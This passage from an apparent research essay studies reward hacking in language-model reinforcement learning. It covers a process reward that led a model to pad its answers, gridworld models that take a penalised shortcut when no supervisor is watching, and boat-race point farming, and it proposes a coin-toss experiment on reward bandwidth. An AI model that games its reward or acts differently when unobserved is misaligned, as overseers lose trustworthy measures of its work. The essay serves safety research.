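The sparsest reward produced the best result, but the rewards differed in accuracy as well as density. The outcome reward was based on the correct answer, while the other two came from models that weren't given it. The evaluation used only 100 problems, so the scores have an error of about 5 points either way. Each run also had only 1,600 attempts, so even the smallest adapter may not have come close to reaching its capacity.

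Only the process reward led to hacking. A separate model scored how plausible each step of an answer looked, with every new line counted as a step, and the algorithm added up the scores of all the steps still to come. Long answers therefore produced very large updates. The model wrote more and more steps until it ran out of space before giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero by training steps 60–80. Gernitis attributes this to the reward's structure rather than its density, which seems right because the denser teacher signal stayed stable.

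DeepSeek's developers had already decided against process rewards for DeepSeek-R1. In their 2025 paper on the model, they explain that a step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable once a model does the scoring, and said that retraining that model would take extra resources and complicate training. The student project ran into at least the first and last of these problems.

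Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, held the reward fixed and changed how finely the algorithm assigned credit to individual steps. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text games for language models. In one game, a short route crosses a square where the model loses points only if a supervisor is present, but a hidden score always counts the violation. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, and with GiGPO, which also compares actions that different attempts took from the same position.

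Both methods converged on the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models never explored the safe route, so analyzing their attempts in finer detail could not recover it. This result is also to be expected because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so helping a model learn more precisely from that reward would not teach it to avoid the shortcut.

Exploration mattered more clearly in another game, a boat race in which models collected points by moving back and forth over one square. Larger models levelled off at about 22 points this way, although completing laps could have earned around 50. The reward favoured the intended behaviour, but the models never tried it. In the supervisor game, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.

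### An experiment that would isolate bandwidth

None of these experiments measures how quickly hacking begins when the same proxy reward carries more or less information. GiGPO comes close, but it extracts more information from the reward without adding any. Even partial credit, which does add information, changes the proxy slightly.

A cleaner experiment would keep each attempt's average reward the same and vary only the noise. Researchers could give each attempt a score between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on the share of tests it passed. They would then toss a biased coin one or more times, with a chance of heads equal to the score, and use the share of heads as the reward instead of the score itself.

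| Tosses per attempt | Possible rewards | Most the reward could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 16 | 17 | 4.1 bits |

An attempt that passes every test would earn 0.8 on average in every version, so the same behaviour would remain the best and only the amount of information would change. If half of all attempts passed every test and the other half passed none, one toss would carry 0.28 bits about which kind of attempt it was, and 16 tosses would carry almost a full bit. The researchers would have to stop GRPO from dividing by the group's standard deviation, because the extra noise would otherwise shrink the updates. They would also need to make only one update per batch to avoid clipping.

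The tests would contain a loophole that the starting model occasionally exploits, and a matching set of tasks without the loophole would show how fast the model learns the intended skill. If hacking began after the same number of steps with one toss as with 16, bandwidth would not be the main limit on how fast the model learns the exploit. If hacking began sooner with 16, we could compare that speed-up with the one on the matching tasks to see whether scarce information slows learning of the exploit more or less than learning of the skill.

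Further runs could separate the other explanations. One set would use a single toss per attempt but four times as many attempts per step. If hacking started earlier in these runs than with four tosses per attempt, the model had been held back by too few chances to try the exploit, and not only by too little information about each try. A second set would start from models fine-tuned on different numbers of hacks. A third would fix the loophole in some of the tasks, which changes the accuracy of the feedback. Each set would need many runs, since Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varies widely even with the same recipe.

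These experiments would measure when a model starts using an exploit. To learn about its goals, researchers could save checkpoints from every version and give them Højmark and colleagues' test, which changes what a model believes its grader rewards. Comparing checkpoints that hack equally often would then show whether richer feedback makes a model more likely to pursue reward itself or only helps it learn the exploit sooner.
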